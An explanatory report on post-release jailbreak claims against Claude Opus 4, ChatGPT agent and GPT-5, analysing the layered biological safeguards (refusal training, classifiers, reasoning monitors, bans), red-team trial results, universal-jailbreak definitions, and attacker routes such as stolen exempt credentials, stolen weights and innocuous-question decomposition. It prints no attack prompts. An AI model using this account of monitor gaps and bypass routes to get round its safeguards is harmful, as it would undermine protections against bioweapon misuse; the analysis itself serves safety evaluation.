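# Jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 after release, and what they showed about biological safeguards

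## What are biological safeguards, and what counts as a jailbreak?

Biological safeguards are the measures a developer uses to stop an AI model from helping anyone make or use a biological weapon. A jailbreak is any way of getting the model to give answers that those safeguards should block. In 2025 the American companies Anthropic (maker of Claude) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) released models with stronger biological safeguards than they had used before, and argued publicly that the protections were good enough for release. Outsiders began announcing jailbreaks almost immediately. How much each one shows about the safeguards depends on which part of them failed and for how many questions.

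### Why biology, and why "precautionary"

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, although Anthropic at first aimed its new measures only at biological weapons. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document for a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and runs code on its own, groups biology with chemistry but prioritizes biology because its potential harm is more severe. A replicating pathogen can spread far beyond the people it first infects.

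The companies worry most about people who lack training. Anthropic's threshold covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy a CBRN weapon. OpenAI's covers models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* (Nolan, 2025) reported this concern when ChatGPT Agent was released. OpenAI also considered the risk that a model could help experts cause harm.

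A developer cannot block the whole subject without hindering people who develop vaccines and drugs, because much of the knowledge they need would also help a weapon-maker. OpenAI therefore sorts biological content into three categories: help with weaponisation, which it considers unlikely to have any legitimate use; high-risk "dual-use" help, which could serve medicine or a weapon; and general explanation, which would not directly enable anyone to do laboratory work. Most of the difficulty is with dual-use material, where a safeguard that is too strict obstructs honest researchers.

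Anthropic and OpenAI turned on their protections because they could no longer confidently rule out that their models had crossed the danger threshold, but neither claimed that its model definitely had. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections it had never applied to a model before. It wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them, and it kept open the option of removing them later. In July OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent met its threshold, which it calls High capability, and in August it used the same wording for gpt-5-thinking, the slower reasoning model in GPT-5. A later jailbreak could therefore show that a protection was weak without showing how dangerous the model was.

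### The layers of a safeguarded system

The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. OpenAI trained its models to refuse all help with weaponisation and to keep their answers on dual-use topics general, without actionable detail. Refusal training alone has a poor record. Anthropic acknowledged that anyone could find public jailbreaks that got around the refusals of most models of the time, and it added more layers mainly for this reason.

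Another safeguard is the classifier, a separate model that scans prompts or answers and blocks or flags those on forbidden subjects. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models trained on artificial examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. They check both the user's messages and the model's output in real time. OpenAI uses two stages. A fast classifier first determines whether a text concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model, the monitor, determines which category of biological content the answer falls into and so whether the user may see it. The system checks the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

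Other checks run alongside the conversation or after it. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline, where they can take longer because no user is waiting for a reply. It also hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses privately. OpenAI combines automated scanning with review by human specialists, bans users who seek help with biological threats, and may report extreme cases to the police.

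Bans are harder to apply when a customer builds its own product on the model, because OpenAI may see only one account for thousands of people. For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a label that lets these customers mark individual users, so OpenAI can block one user without cutting off the rest. These later checks may come too late to prevent a first harmful answer, but they limit how long someone can keep collecting more.

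Anthropic also exempts some users from the real-time classifiers after manually checking their organisation, their compliance with its policies and their information security. OpenAI planned a narrower exemption for vetted life scientists, who would get detailed answers to dual-use questions while the system still blocked weaponisation. An attacker might get around the classifiers by stealing an exempt user's credentials, so Anthropic monitors exempt accounts and searches for leaked ones.

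### Why breaking one layer need not break the system

An attacker who gets around a model's refusal training still has to get the answer past the classifiers and avoid a ban long enough to ask the next question. OpenAI published separate figures for its layers. Through training alone, gpt-5-thinking responded safely to 92.1% of difficult prompts written by people with biosafety-relevant doctorates. The fast classifier detected 96.0% of biology-related content in a sample modelled on ordinary traffic, and the monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous material in a deliberately hard test set. If the layers failed independently, these rates imply that about 1.5% of the difficult prompts would get through.

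That figure is probably too optimistic. The rates come from different test sets, and a determined attacker keeps adjusting prompts that have already got past the first layer. Layers can also share a weakness. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. Making the monitor stricter also risks more false alarms, which made up about a third of its alarms on the hard test set.

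In one test of GPT-5's layered safeguards before its release, OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biological fields, who spent about 380 hours over ten days looking for jailbreaks and reported 46 candidates. Most of the reports contained some forbidden content. OpenAI judged that only three contained information specific enough to be of practical use for a weapon, and concluded that the monitor would have blocked those three.

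The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, got further, finding several attacks that overcame the model's refusals without making its answers worse, although the monitor then flagged the content. One of its attacks evaded every layer. OpenAI was still patching that one when it published its account, and argued that anybody developing such an attack in ordinary use would have set off enough alarms to be banned. The layered design thus stopped most of the attacks the testers tried, but OpenAI knew before release that it had not stopped all of them.

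### One borrowed book or a copied key

A library keeps some books in a locked room. One visitor persuades the porter to fetch him a single book, but he needs a new story to get another, and by then the porter may be suspicious. A second visitor copies the key and can come back for any book in the room.

A query-specific jailbreak obtains the answer to one question and needs reworking for the next, while a universal jailbreak works on most of the harmful questions in a domain. The companies' safety arguments depend on this difference. Anthropic and OpenAI both expect that an attacker would need a model's help over weeks or months, and Anthropic speaks of dozens of queries. On that assumption, universal jailbreaks are the main danger, and Anthropic stated that its ASL-3 measures do not aim to defend against non-universal ones. It acknowledged some doubt about the assumption, since a person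 might obtain a usable plan quickly and then carry it out without the model.

How many books the key must open varies from one source to another:

- Anthropic worries about attacks that obtain detailed, accurate and comprehensive information for the majority of questions in a domain. It calls these "highly effective" universal jailbreaks, so an attack that unlocks every question but returns vague or wrong answers would fall short.
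- OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for one prompt that answers all ten questions in a set on biological and chemical safety.
- FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), counts an attack as universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

An attack that gets the model to answer eight out of ten questions would therefore count as universal under FAR.AI's definition but would not meet the requirements of OpenAI's challenge.

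A public challenge that Anthropic ran on an earlier version of its classifiers shows how much the two kinds of jailbreak can differ. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. After getting seven answers, those four needed at least three more hours of work to get the last. Anthropic therefore treats universality as a matter of degree. An attack would be more helpful to someone who wanted a weapon if it worked on more questions and did less damage to the quality of the answers.

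### Testing before and after release

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, and the conditions of the test affect what a result means. Before release, testers usually work under an agreement with the developer and with its help. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) gives the fullest description, covering work with UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, UK AISI and OpenAI staff met about once a week. OpenAI gave the British team prototypes of the safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, the written reasoning of the monitor models, and "helpful-only" models, which have certain guardrails removed. It also switched off the bans that would have interrupted the team's work. The team filed more than a dozen detailed reports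 of weaknesses, and the two sides repeated the cycle of attack and repair.

Such testers can find faults that a stranger would take far longer to find, or would never find, so their success is weak evidence of how easily an ordinary user could do the same. Their failure is more reassuring, but only about the version they tested. Anthropic cautioned that the classifiers it deployed might be less robust than those in its public challenge, because they were smaller and designed to raise fewer false alarms. The public also learns of most of this work through the developers. Anthropic published its safeguards report with passages removed, and OpenAI published only a summary of its own.

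After release, anybody with an account can try to jailbreak the model. These testers get no inside information and risk a ban, but they attack the product that people use, and any number of them can take part. They also choose their own questions and decide what counts as success, which makes their claims harder to compare with the developer's. For example, a tester might report a jailbreak after getting an answer about explosives, which does not test a classifier that looks only for biology. Another might claim a universal jailbreak after getting an answer to one biological question, which is not enough to establish one.

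For GPT-5, it also matters which model replied. GPT-5 is a system that sends some questions to a fast model and harder ones to a reasoning model. The biological monitoring described in OpenAI's safety document covers the reasoning model and its smaller version, so a reported jailbreak of "GPT-5" may involve a part of the system that the strongest safeguards did not cover.

Bug bounties fall between these two settings. OpenAI opened its bounty for ChatGPT agent on the day of release, so entrants attacked the finished product. But they had to apply to take part, and OpenAI set the questions.

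### Releases and first public claims

- **22 May 2025, Claude Opus 4.** This is the date that Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, gives for Anthropic's ASL-3 announcement; the blogger thezvi, in *Claude 4 You*, reported a day-one jailbreak by the pseudonymous Pliny, "at least for the basic stuff", and a universal one that FAR.AI found in a six-hour test.
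- **17 July 2025, ChatGPT agent.** The first attacks on the public record came from OpenAI itself, which disclosed on release day that UK AISI had found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions, and that it had patched them all.
- **7 August 2025, GPT-5.** At least three groups claimed jailbreaks within a day, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*, and the instructions they reported obtaining concerned explosive devices, not biology.

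## What did Anthropic claim for Claude Opus 4, and what would have refuted it?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a written argument that the model's safeguards were good enough, as its Responsible Scaling Policy required. In that public policy, Anthropic commits to stronger protections for more dangerous models. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, according to Anthropic's version history (Anthropic, 2026). It required any model that needed ASL-3 to have safeguards that would make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model's CBRN capabilities. The policy gave no measure of robustness, and Anthropic acknowledged at the start of its safeguards report that people could reasonably read the phrase in more than one way. Whether a jailbreak refuted the claim therefore depends on the reading Anthropic chose.

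### "Significant obstacles"

Anthropic took the phrase to require it to identify the most likely ways AI could help individuals obtain and use CBRN weapons, and to put significant obstacles in their way. It rejected stricter readings that would require the safeguards to cover every path to harm, however unlikely, or to work every time. Because the policy required a plan for repairing breaches quickly, Anthropic inferred that a breach alone would not count as failure. It also noted that the policy calls for "proportional" and "iterative" risk management, and argued that the burdens of extreme restrictions would outweigh their benefits.

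When Anthropic made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and it set out to end that. By May 2025, Anthropic believed that developing or obtaining one that would extract CBRN information had become "significantly more difficult". It did not say how much more difficult, because it thought nobody could yet measure the risk of AI-assisted weapons with any confidence. A single successful jailbreak would refute this comparative claim only if it took so little effort that jailbreaking clearly had not become much harder.

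The policy's detailed criteria require more. Anthropic had to show through red-teaming that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to be able to consistently extract information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. It had to find and repair breaches fast enough that the system as a whole did not meaningfully help an attacker. It also had to specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk was staying within the accepted range. Outsiders can test these criteria more easily than "significant obstacles", but they need to know the baseline. Anthropic counted only harm beyond what attackers could have done with the tools of 2023, which excludes answers that a search engine would have found that year.

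### An attacker who needs weeks of help

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a companion to the safeguards report, explains most fully why an attacker would need the model for weeks or months. Anthropic concluded that CBRN weapons projects demand a lot of knowledge and skill, often fail, and frequently have one or more steps where people get stuck. It reached this view after consulting biosecurity specialists at the consultancy Deloitte, at the research organisation SecureBio, and at a meeting arranged by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

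Anthropic kept the specific scenarios secret to avoid encouraging anyone to try them. That is sensible, but outsiders therefore cannot check whether the assumption fits the scenarios, or know which questions an attacker would need to ask. Anthropic "provisionally" left out of its main analysis any threat that needs only a short exchange with the model, and said that its protection against such threats was weaker. It also did not aim to stop people from extracting single facts that are already easy to find.

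Anthropic also admitted that it was often unclear whether a universal jailbreak that made the model's answers slightly worse would still count as "highly effective", so almost any real case could be disputed.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic paper that introduced the classifiers, uses a simple model to show why universality matters. Suppose a project has N steps, the attacker needs help with each, and a jailbreak gets a detailed answer 60% of the time and a partial one otherwise. The chance of getting detailed answers for every step is 0.6 to the power N, which is about 22% for three steps and 0.6% for ten. On these assumptions, a safeguard that often fails could still prevent a long project from succeeding.

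The model probably overstates how well the safeguard works. It treats the steps as independent, but a jailbreak that works on one question is more likely to work on a similar one, and an attacker who fails can try again. Sharma and colleagues offered the model only as an illustration.

### Seven routes to a weapon

Anthropic considered seven ways in which such an attacker might get help:

1. Using a highly effective universal jailbreak that is already public, meaning that a web search for terms like "jailbreak" would readily turn it up.
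2. Finding one without anyone else's help and keeping it secret.
3. Getting a secret one from somebody else, for example on a black market.
4. Misusing an exemption from the classifiers, either by gaining approval as a trusted customer or by stealing such a customer's credentials.
5. Stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and running a private copy without the safeguards.
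6. Using an unprotected copy that another thief has made widely available.
7. Asking innocent-looking questions whose answers add up to help with a weapon.

Anthropic thought that public jailbreaks were the most likely route and that the other six were unlikely. It argued that to benefit from a secret jailbreak, an attacker would have to find one well before bounty hunters and hobbyists did, because Anthropic could fix the weakness once it found out. A black-market buyer would also need a seller whose other customers all kept quiet, and would run an extra risk of detection.

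This argument assumes that different people tend to find the same weaknesses. If a system has many separate weaknesses, an attacker's private jailbreak could keep working long after Anthropic has fixed the ones other people found. Anthropic's argument that innocent-looking questions would not get past the safeguards is weaker still, since the only reason it gave was that it had designed the classifiers to block them.

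### One day in five to ten

Anthropic quantified only one part of its claim. It expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every 5 to 10, or 3 to 6 days in a 30-day month.

The number of jailbreaks that fit into those days depends on how long each one works. If n new jailbreaks appear in 30 days, each works for r days before Anthropic blocks it, and no two overlap, the share of days with a working jailbreak is n × r / 30. Anthropic said it could often adjust its classifiers to deal with a new weakness in 1 to 10 days. The table gives the largest number of public jailbreaks per 30 days that would be consistent with the forecast.

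| Days each jailbreak works | Limit at 1 day in 10 | Limit at 1 day in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If each repair took one day, Anthropic could have three to six public jailbreaks a month and stay within the forecast. If repairs took ten days, even one jailbreak a month would leave the model exposed on a third of all days, well beyond the forecast. Staying within it would mean no more than one jailbreak every 50 to 100 days. The speed of repair therefore matters as much as the difficulty of finding a jailbreak. The repair time counts from when the jailbreak becomes public, which may be before Anthropic notices it.

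Anthropic warned that some attacks might reveal deeper flaws that would take weeks or months to fix. A public jailbreak that worked for 60 days would use up 300 days' allowance, even at the top of the range.

The forecast is an expectation rather than a limit. If such jailbreaks proved far more common than forecast, Anthropic thought it would very likely notice and consider costly countermeasures. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy, would have to investigate any change that could seriously weaken the safety argument, and act within 30 days. That is slow by the forecast's standard, because 30 days of continuous exposure would equal the exposure forecast for five to ten months. Anthropic listed possible responses, such as stronger classifiers and larger bounties, but described them as examples and did not commit to any.

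An outsider would struggle to prove the forecast wrong. Anthropic did not specify the period over which to average the days. Mostly, only Anthropic can establish whether a jailbreak is highly effective, because a tester has to compare the jailbroken model's answers with those of a helpful-only model, which Anthropic does not offer to the public. Publishing the answers as proof could also be dangerous.

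Anthropic added in a footnote that if its output classifiers failed and let the model answer harmful questions, it would regard this as similar to, and in fact worse than, a period with a universal jailbreak available. It expected such failures to be rare. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, from May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges.

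Webull, apparently describing the same lapse, reported that Anthropic had fixed it and found no evidence of misuse. The lapse does not count directly towards the forecast, since these platforms were not open to the public, but it weakens the assumption that Anthropic would quickly notice when its classifiers were not running.

### 405 invited testers and ten questions

Anthropic's evidence came from two large trials with human attackers, a set of automated tests, and an experiment on repairing weaknesses. In the earlier trial, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, protected by a prototype of the classifiers, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They estimated that 183 people took an active part and spent a total of about 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic's usual figure of "over 3,000 hours"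 is the low end of that range.

Testers had to get answers to ten CBRN questions with a single jailbreak. An answer counted if it contained at least half the relevant detail that a helpful-only model would typically give. None of the 113 reported jailbreaks worked on all ten questions, although nine worked on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, none worked on more than five.

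The finding that nobody discovered a universal jailbreak therefore depends on the definition. Sharma and colleagues defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on the "vast majority" of questions in a domain, but by May Anthropic had changed this to "the majority". Nine of the attacks would have met the later definition on the number of questions alone, since seven out of ten is a majority. But that definition also requires "comprehensive" answers, and answers with half the normal detail probably don't qualify.

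The prototype was also so strict that it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which would be unworkable in any commercial product. One attack at first appeared to be universal, but investigation showed that a programming error had let a short stretch of text through after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a failure of the classifiers, although it makes little difference to an attacker which part of the system is at fault. In its May report, however, Anthropic said that it would treat infrastructure failures of this kind as real vulnerabilities.

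They also replayed a sample of the testers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a helpful-only model, probably because testers had changed the meaning of many questions while trying to get past the classifiers. Refusal training reduced the rate only to about 14%. Adding a classifier on the user's messages cut it to 2%, and adding a second on the model's answers cut it to 0.5%. Anthropic's claim depends almost entirely on the classifiers, so a jailbreak that gets past only the refusal training is little evidence against it.

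### The public challenge

Anthropic held its public challenge on chemical weapons in February 2025, with a newer version of the classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the first question, four got the model to answer all eight. Anthropic estimated that this took each of them at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which shares its title with the paper, gives details that the safeguards report leaves out. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days of the week-long challenge. Anthropic accepted only one of the four jailbreaks as universal. It called another borderline because its finder had to feed the model parts of the last answer and substantially rework the attack for some other questions.

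The 50-hour average describes only the people who succeeded. Anthropic estimated the total effort at about 3,700 hours. If the four winners accounted for about 200 of those, the other 335 people spent a little over ten hours each. Most of them gave up after far fewer hours than any winner needed, so the challenge shows that a universal jailbreak took skilled people days of work, but not how many of the others would have found one if they had kept going.

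In some ways Anthropic made the task easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. On the sixth question, testers needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in ordinary use it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weaknesses those people found.

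Anthropic later used the 50-hour figure to judge whether its bug bounty paid enough. A top reward of $26,000 for 50 hours' work comes to $520 an hour, which may well attract a hobbyist or a security researcher. But we can infer little from it about someone who wants the jailbreak for a weapon and doesn't plan to sell it.

### From the prototype to the product

Neither trial tested the classifiers that Anthropic put on Claude Opus 4. To compare them with the earlier system, which had withstood the invited testers, Anthropic ran both against attacks from its earlier bug bounty that had obtained at least half the detail that a helpful-only model gives. The earlier system blocked 93.1% of these attacks. The release candidate, the version that Anthropic was preparing for launch, blocked 98.3%, so it let through about a quarter as many. Anthropic also applied various known attacks to 25 harmful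 biology questions, which gave about 10,000 test cases, and blocked 99.7% of them.

The reasoning is that if the old system withstood thousands of hours of attack, and the new one blocks more of the same attacks, the new one should hold up at least as well. But the testers developed those attacks against an early version. Attackers adapt to a new system's weaknesses, and testing it with a fixed set of old prompts doesn't measure how quickly they would find those weaknesses.

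The release candidate blocked smaller shares of two public question sets on hazardous biology, 64.6% of WMDP and 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic had not expected to block everything in them, because both sets exclude the most dangerous questions by design. The candidate did block all the material from an internal trial on planning a biological attack.

Closer to the release, Anthropic invited selected researchers to attack an updated version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the previous model, until 18 May (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). Anthropic wrote in the safeguards report that this bounty and other red-teaming had uncovered a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and that it had found remedies for all of them. Most of the jailbreaks, but not all, produced much poorer answers than an unprotected model would give.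 Showing that Claude Opus 4 had a jailbreak would therefore not be enough to refute the claim, because Anthropic had said that it expected more to emerge before any outsider had demonstrated one.

To test how well it could repair such weaknesses, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from the trial with invited testers and split them into an earlier and a later half. Anthropic used a language model to generate variations on the attacks in the earlier half, trained a new classifier on them, and tested the classifier on the later half. The attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though putting it into service could take days. Retraining is therefore a small part of the 1 to 10 days in the forecast. Most of that time would go to other steps, such as deciding how to respond and installing the new classifier.

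Dividing the prompts by date fairly imitated real life, where a developer learns from past attacks and then faces new ones. But both halves came from the same pool of people attacking the same system. Anthropic acknowledged that retraining helps less against unfamiliar attacks, which are likely to take the longest to fix. Retraining also raised the share of harmless questions that the classifiers wrongly blocked in one set of advanced biology questions, from 17.9% to 21.5%.

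Anthropic did not guarantee that the smaller classifiers on Claude Opus 4 would be as robust as those in the trials. Results also depend heavily on the questions. In the trial with invited testers, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so an attacker who needed the easier answers would face a weaker defence than the averages suggest.

There is good evidence that the classifiers had turned jailbreaking from a task of minutes into one of many hours, at least for chemistry and on an older model. The evidence for the figure of 1 day in 5 to 10 is much weaker, because that figure depends on how often people would publish jailbreaks and how soon Anthropic would notice them, and neither trial measured this.

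### The footnote that limited the claim to biology

Anthropic wrote of CBRN weapons throughout its safeguards report but restricted the scope in footnotes. In one, it stated that the classifiers were initially "focused exclusively on biological weapons" and that it was considering extending them to some other CBRN threats.

The shorter announcement on Anthropic's website, which has the same title, includes a matching footnote that thezvi quoted in *Claude 4 You*. The footnote also gives a reason, which is that Anthropic believed biological weapons "account for the vast majority of the risk". On the day of the release, Anthropic also updated its bug bounty page to ask for universal jailbreaks found on public platforms, and defined the uses of concern as those involving biological threats. The narrower scope was public from the first day, though easy to miss, and outsiders soon disagreed about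 it.

For chemical weapons, Claude Opus 4 still had the refusal training that Anthropic had given its earlier models. A jailbreak that produced instructions for a nerve agent would have shown that this training had failed, but not whether the classifiers worked, because they did not screen for chemical weapons. Anthropic's claim did not cover conventional explosives either, because they are not CBRN weapons. It also did not cover Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model launched alongside Opus, which Anthropic had judged to be well below the danger threshold.

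The restriction is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. Anthropic's best evidence about human attackers came from a challenge on chemical weapons, which the new classifiers did not initially cover. Its policy's danger threshold also includes chemical weapons, and *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* later described the ASL-3 deployment standard as mainly addressing chemical and biological weapons.

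In Anthropic's defence, it had not established that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold, and it read the policy as allowing it to concentrate on the most likely dangers. Still, a reader could reasonably have expected the strongest protections to cover chemistry, but only if they had read the policy without the footnotes.

### Which results would have contradicted it?

These results would have counted against the claim, taking the footnotes into account:

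- **Frequent public jailbreaks for biology.** The forecast would fail if highly effective universal jailbreaks were publicly available on more than about 6 days in 30, month after month.
- **Slow repair.** Anthropic would have failed its own policy's test if it had overlooked a public jailbreak of this kind, or had been unable to repair it, for long enough to give an attacker meaningful help.
- **A cheap universal jailbreak for biology.** If people without special skill could find one in an hour or two, with little loss of quality in the answers, it would be hard to maintain that the task had become significantly more difficult. This would be true even if they reported it privately and Anthropic repaired it the same day. Anthropic promised no minimum number of hours, so a jailbreak that took an expert ten or twenty would be open to argument.
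- **Sustained help by another route.** An attacker might get it through an exempt account, stolen weights or a series of innocent-looking questions. One case would not prove that such events are common, but Anthropic had called each of these routes unlikely.
- **Evidence that a few answers are enough.** If a novice could get serious help from one short conversation, the classifiers might work as Anthropic described and still fail to prevent the harm. A jailbreak alone cannot show this.

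These would not have:

- An answer to one biological question, obtained with an attack that needs reworking for the next.
- A universal jailbreak for chemical weapons, unless one holds Anthropic to the wording of its safeguards report and disregards the footnotes.
- Instructions for explosives, or anything else outside CBRN.
- A universal jailbreak for biology that yields vague or incorrect answers. In a small trial of Anthropic's own, novices who used one jailbreak did no better than those who had only web search.
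- A universal jailbreak for biology that an expert found after days of work and reported privately, and that Anthropic repaired within days.
- Any jailbreak of Claude Sonnet 4.

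## What did OpenAI claim for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and what would have refuted it?

OpenAI's claim was shorter than Anthropic's and harder to test. For ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August, it wrote that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from a model with High biological and chemical capability. The phrase comes from the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards of this standard before OpenAI releases a High-capability model. OpenAI never quantified the remaining risk.

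### Who decides what is sufficient

An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the safeguards meet the standard. It considers how capable the model is, what the threats are, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk other companies' models already create. OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision.

OpenAI could therefore lower its safeguard standard if another developer released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and conclude that overall risk would not meaningfully rise.

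OpenAI's policy also calls for a minimum level of effectiveness for each safeguard. OpenAI published only one for the two products, a requirement that the fast classifier detect at least 95% of biology-related content. The committee worked from a confidential report and may have seen other minimums, but outsiders cannot check whether the safeguards met them. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the standard for High capability "super vague" and said it was very unclear what level of assurance would suffice.

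OpenAI supported the phrase with three narrower claims, in almost the same words for both products:

- Robustness: users cannot cause severe harm by the routes that OpenAI identified.
- Enforcement: if harmful help does reach a user, OpenAI will detect this and respond before it leads to severe harm.
- Access control: security measures reduce the risk that someone steals a helpful-only version.

The policy's own example of a robustness claim is stricter than the wording OpenAI used for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. The claim in the example is that malicious users cannot cause the harm because they cannot get the necessary help from the model. A jailbreak that reliably produced such help would refute that claim. Under the wording used for the two products, OpenAI could reply that the attacker would have failed for another reason.

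Part of the reassurance also came from the models' own capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes gpt-5-thinking as "on the cusp" of High capability and says the company turned on the safeguards mainly to prepare for future updates. OpenAI sounded more worried about ChatGPT agent. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release that product without comprehensive protections.

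### A respiratory virus, over weeks or months

To find where a model might help an attacker, OpenAI and outside biosecurity specialists mapped how someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus and turn it into a weapon. They called a step critical if failing at it would stop or greatly delay the attacker, if different kinds of attackers would go through it, and if AI would be central to completing it. OpenAI relied on this map when it assumed that an attack would take weeks or months of questioning the model.

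The specialists also persuaded OpenAI to guard against experts, whom its High threshold does not cover, so an answer would still matter even if only a trained virologist could use it. OpenAI acknowledged that its analysis depended on assumptions about attackers' motives, resources and effort, and promised to revisit those assumptions if they stopped holding, for example because of laboratories that run experiments for remote customers.

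Because of this concern with viruses, the rules forbid "high-risk dual-use" content, meaning any meaningful help with designing, modifying, growing, stabilising or deploying a self-replicating biological agent. OpenAI acknowledged that experts sometimes disagree about where the boundary lies, and said it preferred to refuse too much.

How the safeguards handled chemistry is less clear. OpenAI's High designation covers biological and chemical capability together, but its published list of forbidden content covers only biology, and the fast classifier passes a conversation to the monitor only if it concerns biology. OpenAI wrote that it also screens the output of some business customers for chemical risks, but didn't explain how. A chemical weapons jailbreak would contradict the headline claim without testing the safeguards that OpenAI described. Anthropic's report and its footnotes left a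 similar gap.

### Which GPT-5 models had the monitors

GPT-5 includes a fast model, a reasoning model, and smaller versions that take over in ChatGPT when a user reaches a usage limit. Developers who build products on OpenAI's models through its API choose a reasoning model directly. OpenAI designated gpt-5-thinking as High and applied the same monitoring to its smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini.

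| Model | Main use at release | Biological monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | Harder questions in ChatGPT; API | All traffic |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | gpt-5-thinking with extra computation, in ChatGPT | All traffic |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | ChatGPT after the usage limit; API | All traffic |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | API | None described |
| gpt-5-main | Most questions in ChatGPT | None described |
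| gpt-5-main-mini | ChatGPT after the usage limit | None described |

The unmonitored models still had some protection, because OpenAI trained both its reasoning and its chat models to give "safe completions", answers that are as helpful as possible without including dangerous detail. Previously, its models guessed whether the user meant harm and then either helped fully or refused.

gpt-5-main was easier to jailbreak than gpt-5-thinking. When OpenAI combined known jailbreaks with requests about non-violent crime, gpt-5-main gave unsafe answers 6.6% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 0.5%. For requests about violence, the rates were 5.2% and 0.1%. GPT-4o, which gpt-5-main replaced, did slightly better than gpt-5-main on both. These tests did not cover biology, but they suggest that anyone looking for a quick jailbreak of "GPT-5" would have found gpt-5-main, the fast model, an easier target.

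OpenAI presumably left gpt-5-main out because it considered the model too weak to need the extra safeguards. That would be reasonable, but OpenAI did not state this reason. If it underestimated the model's ability, most ChatGPT conversations lacked a necessary protection.

### What the safeguards caught

ChatGPT agent responded safely 87.9% of the time to the difficult prompts that OpenAI used to test refusal training, which was less often than gpt-5-thinking. The rate for gpt-5-thinking-mini was 93.6%, slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking's. ChatGPT agent's other safeguards therefore had to handle about one difficult prompt in eight.

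OpenAI used the same monitors for GPT-5 as for ChatGPT agent and therefore did not repeat its measurements, so the monitor's detection rate of 83.8% predates GPT-5. Biology experts labelled the test examples by hand, and OpenAI deliberately included some that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor. The monitor would probably catch a larger share of the dangerous material in ordinary traffic, but that would not show how well it detects messages from a skilled attacker.

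ChatGPT agent shows users a summary of its reasoning and actions. OpenAI acknowledged that forbidden material might appear there briefly even if the system blocked the final answer, but thought this material was unlikely to contain enough detail to be harmful.

OpenAI tested its usual enforcement process on two days of testers' ChatGPT agent traffic. The process queued every active tester for human review, and staff banned their accounts. This is encouraging, but the testers were attacking the product constantly, and someone who spread a few careful questions over several months would be harder to notice.

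Enforcement is more complicated in the API, where GPT-5 was the first High-capability model that OpenAI had offered. OpenAI may demand proof of identity before granting access, interrupt an answer, or withhold answers from suspicious users until the monitor has checked them. Under some customers' contracts, OpenAI does not keep the model's answers, so it can screen them only as the model produces them.

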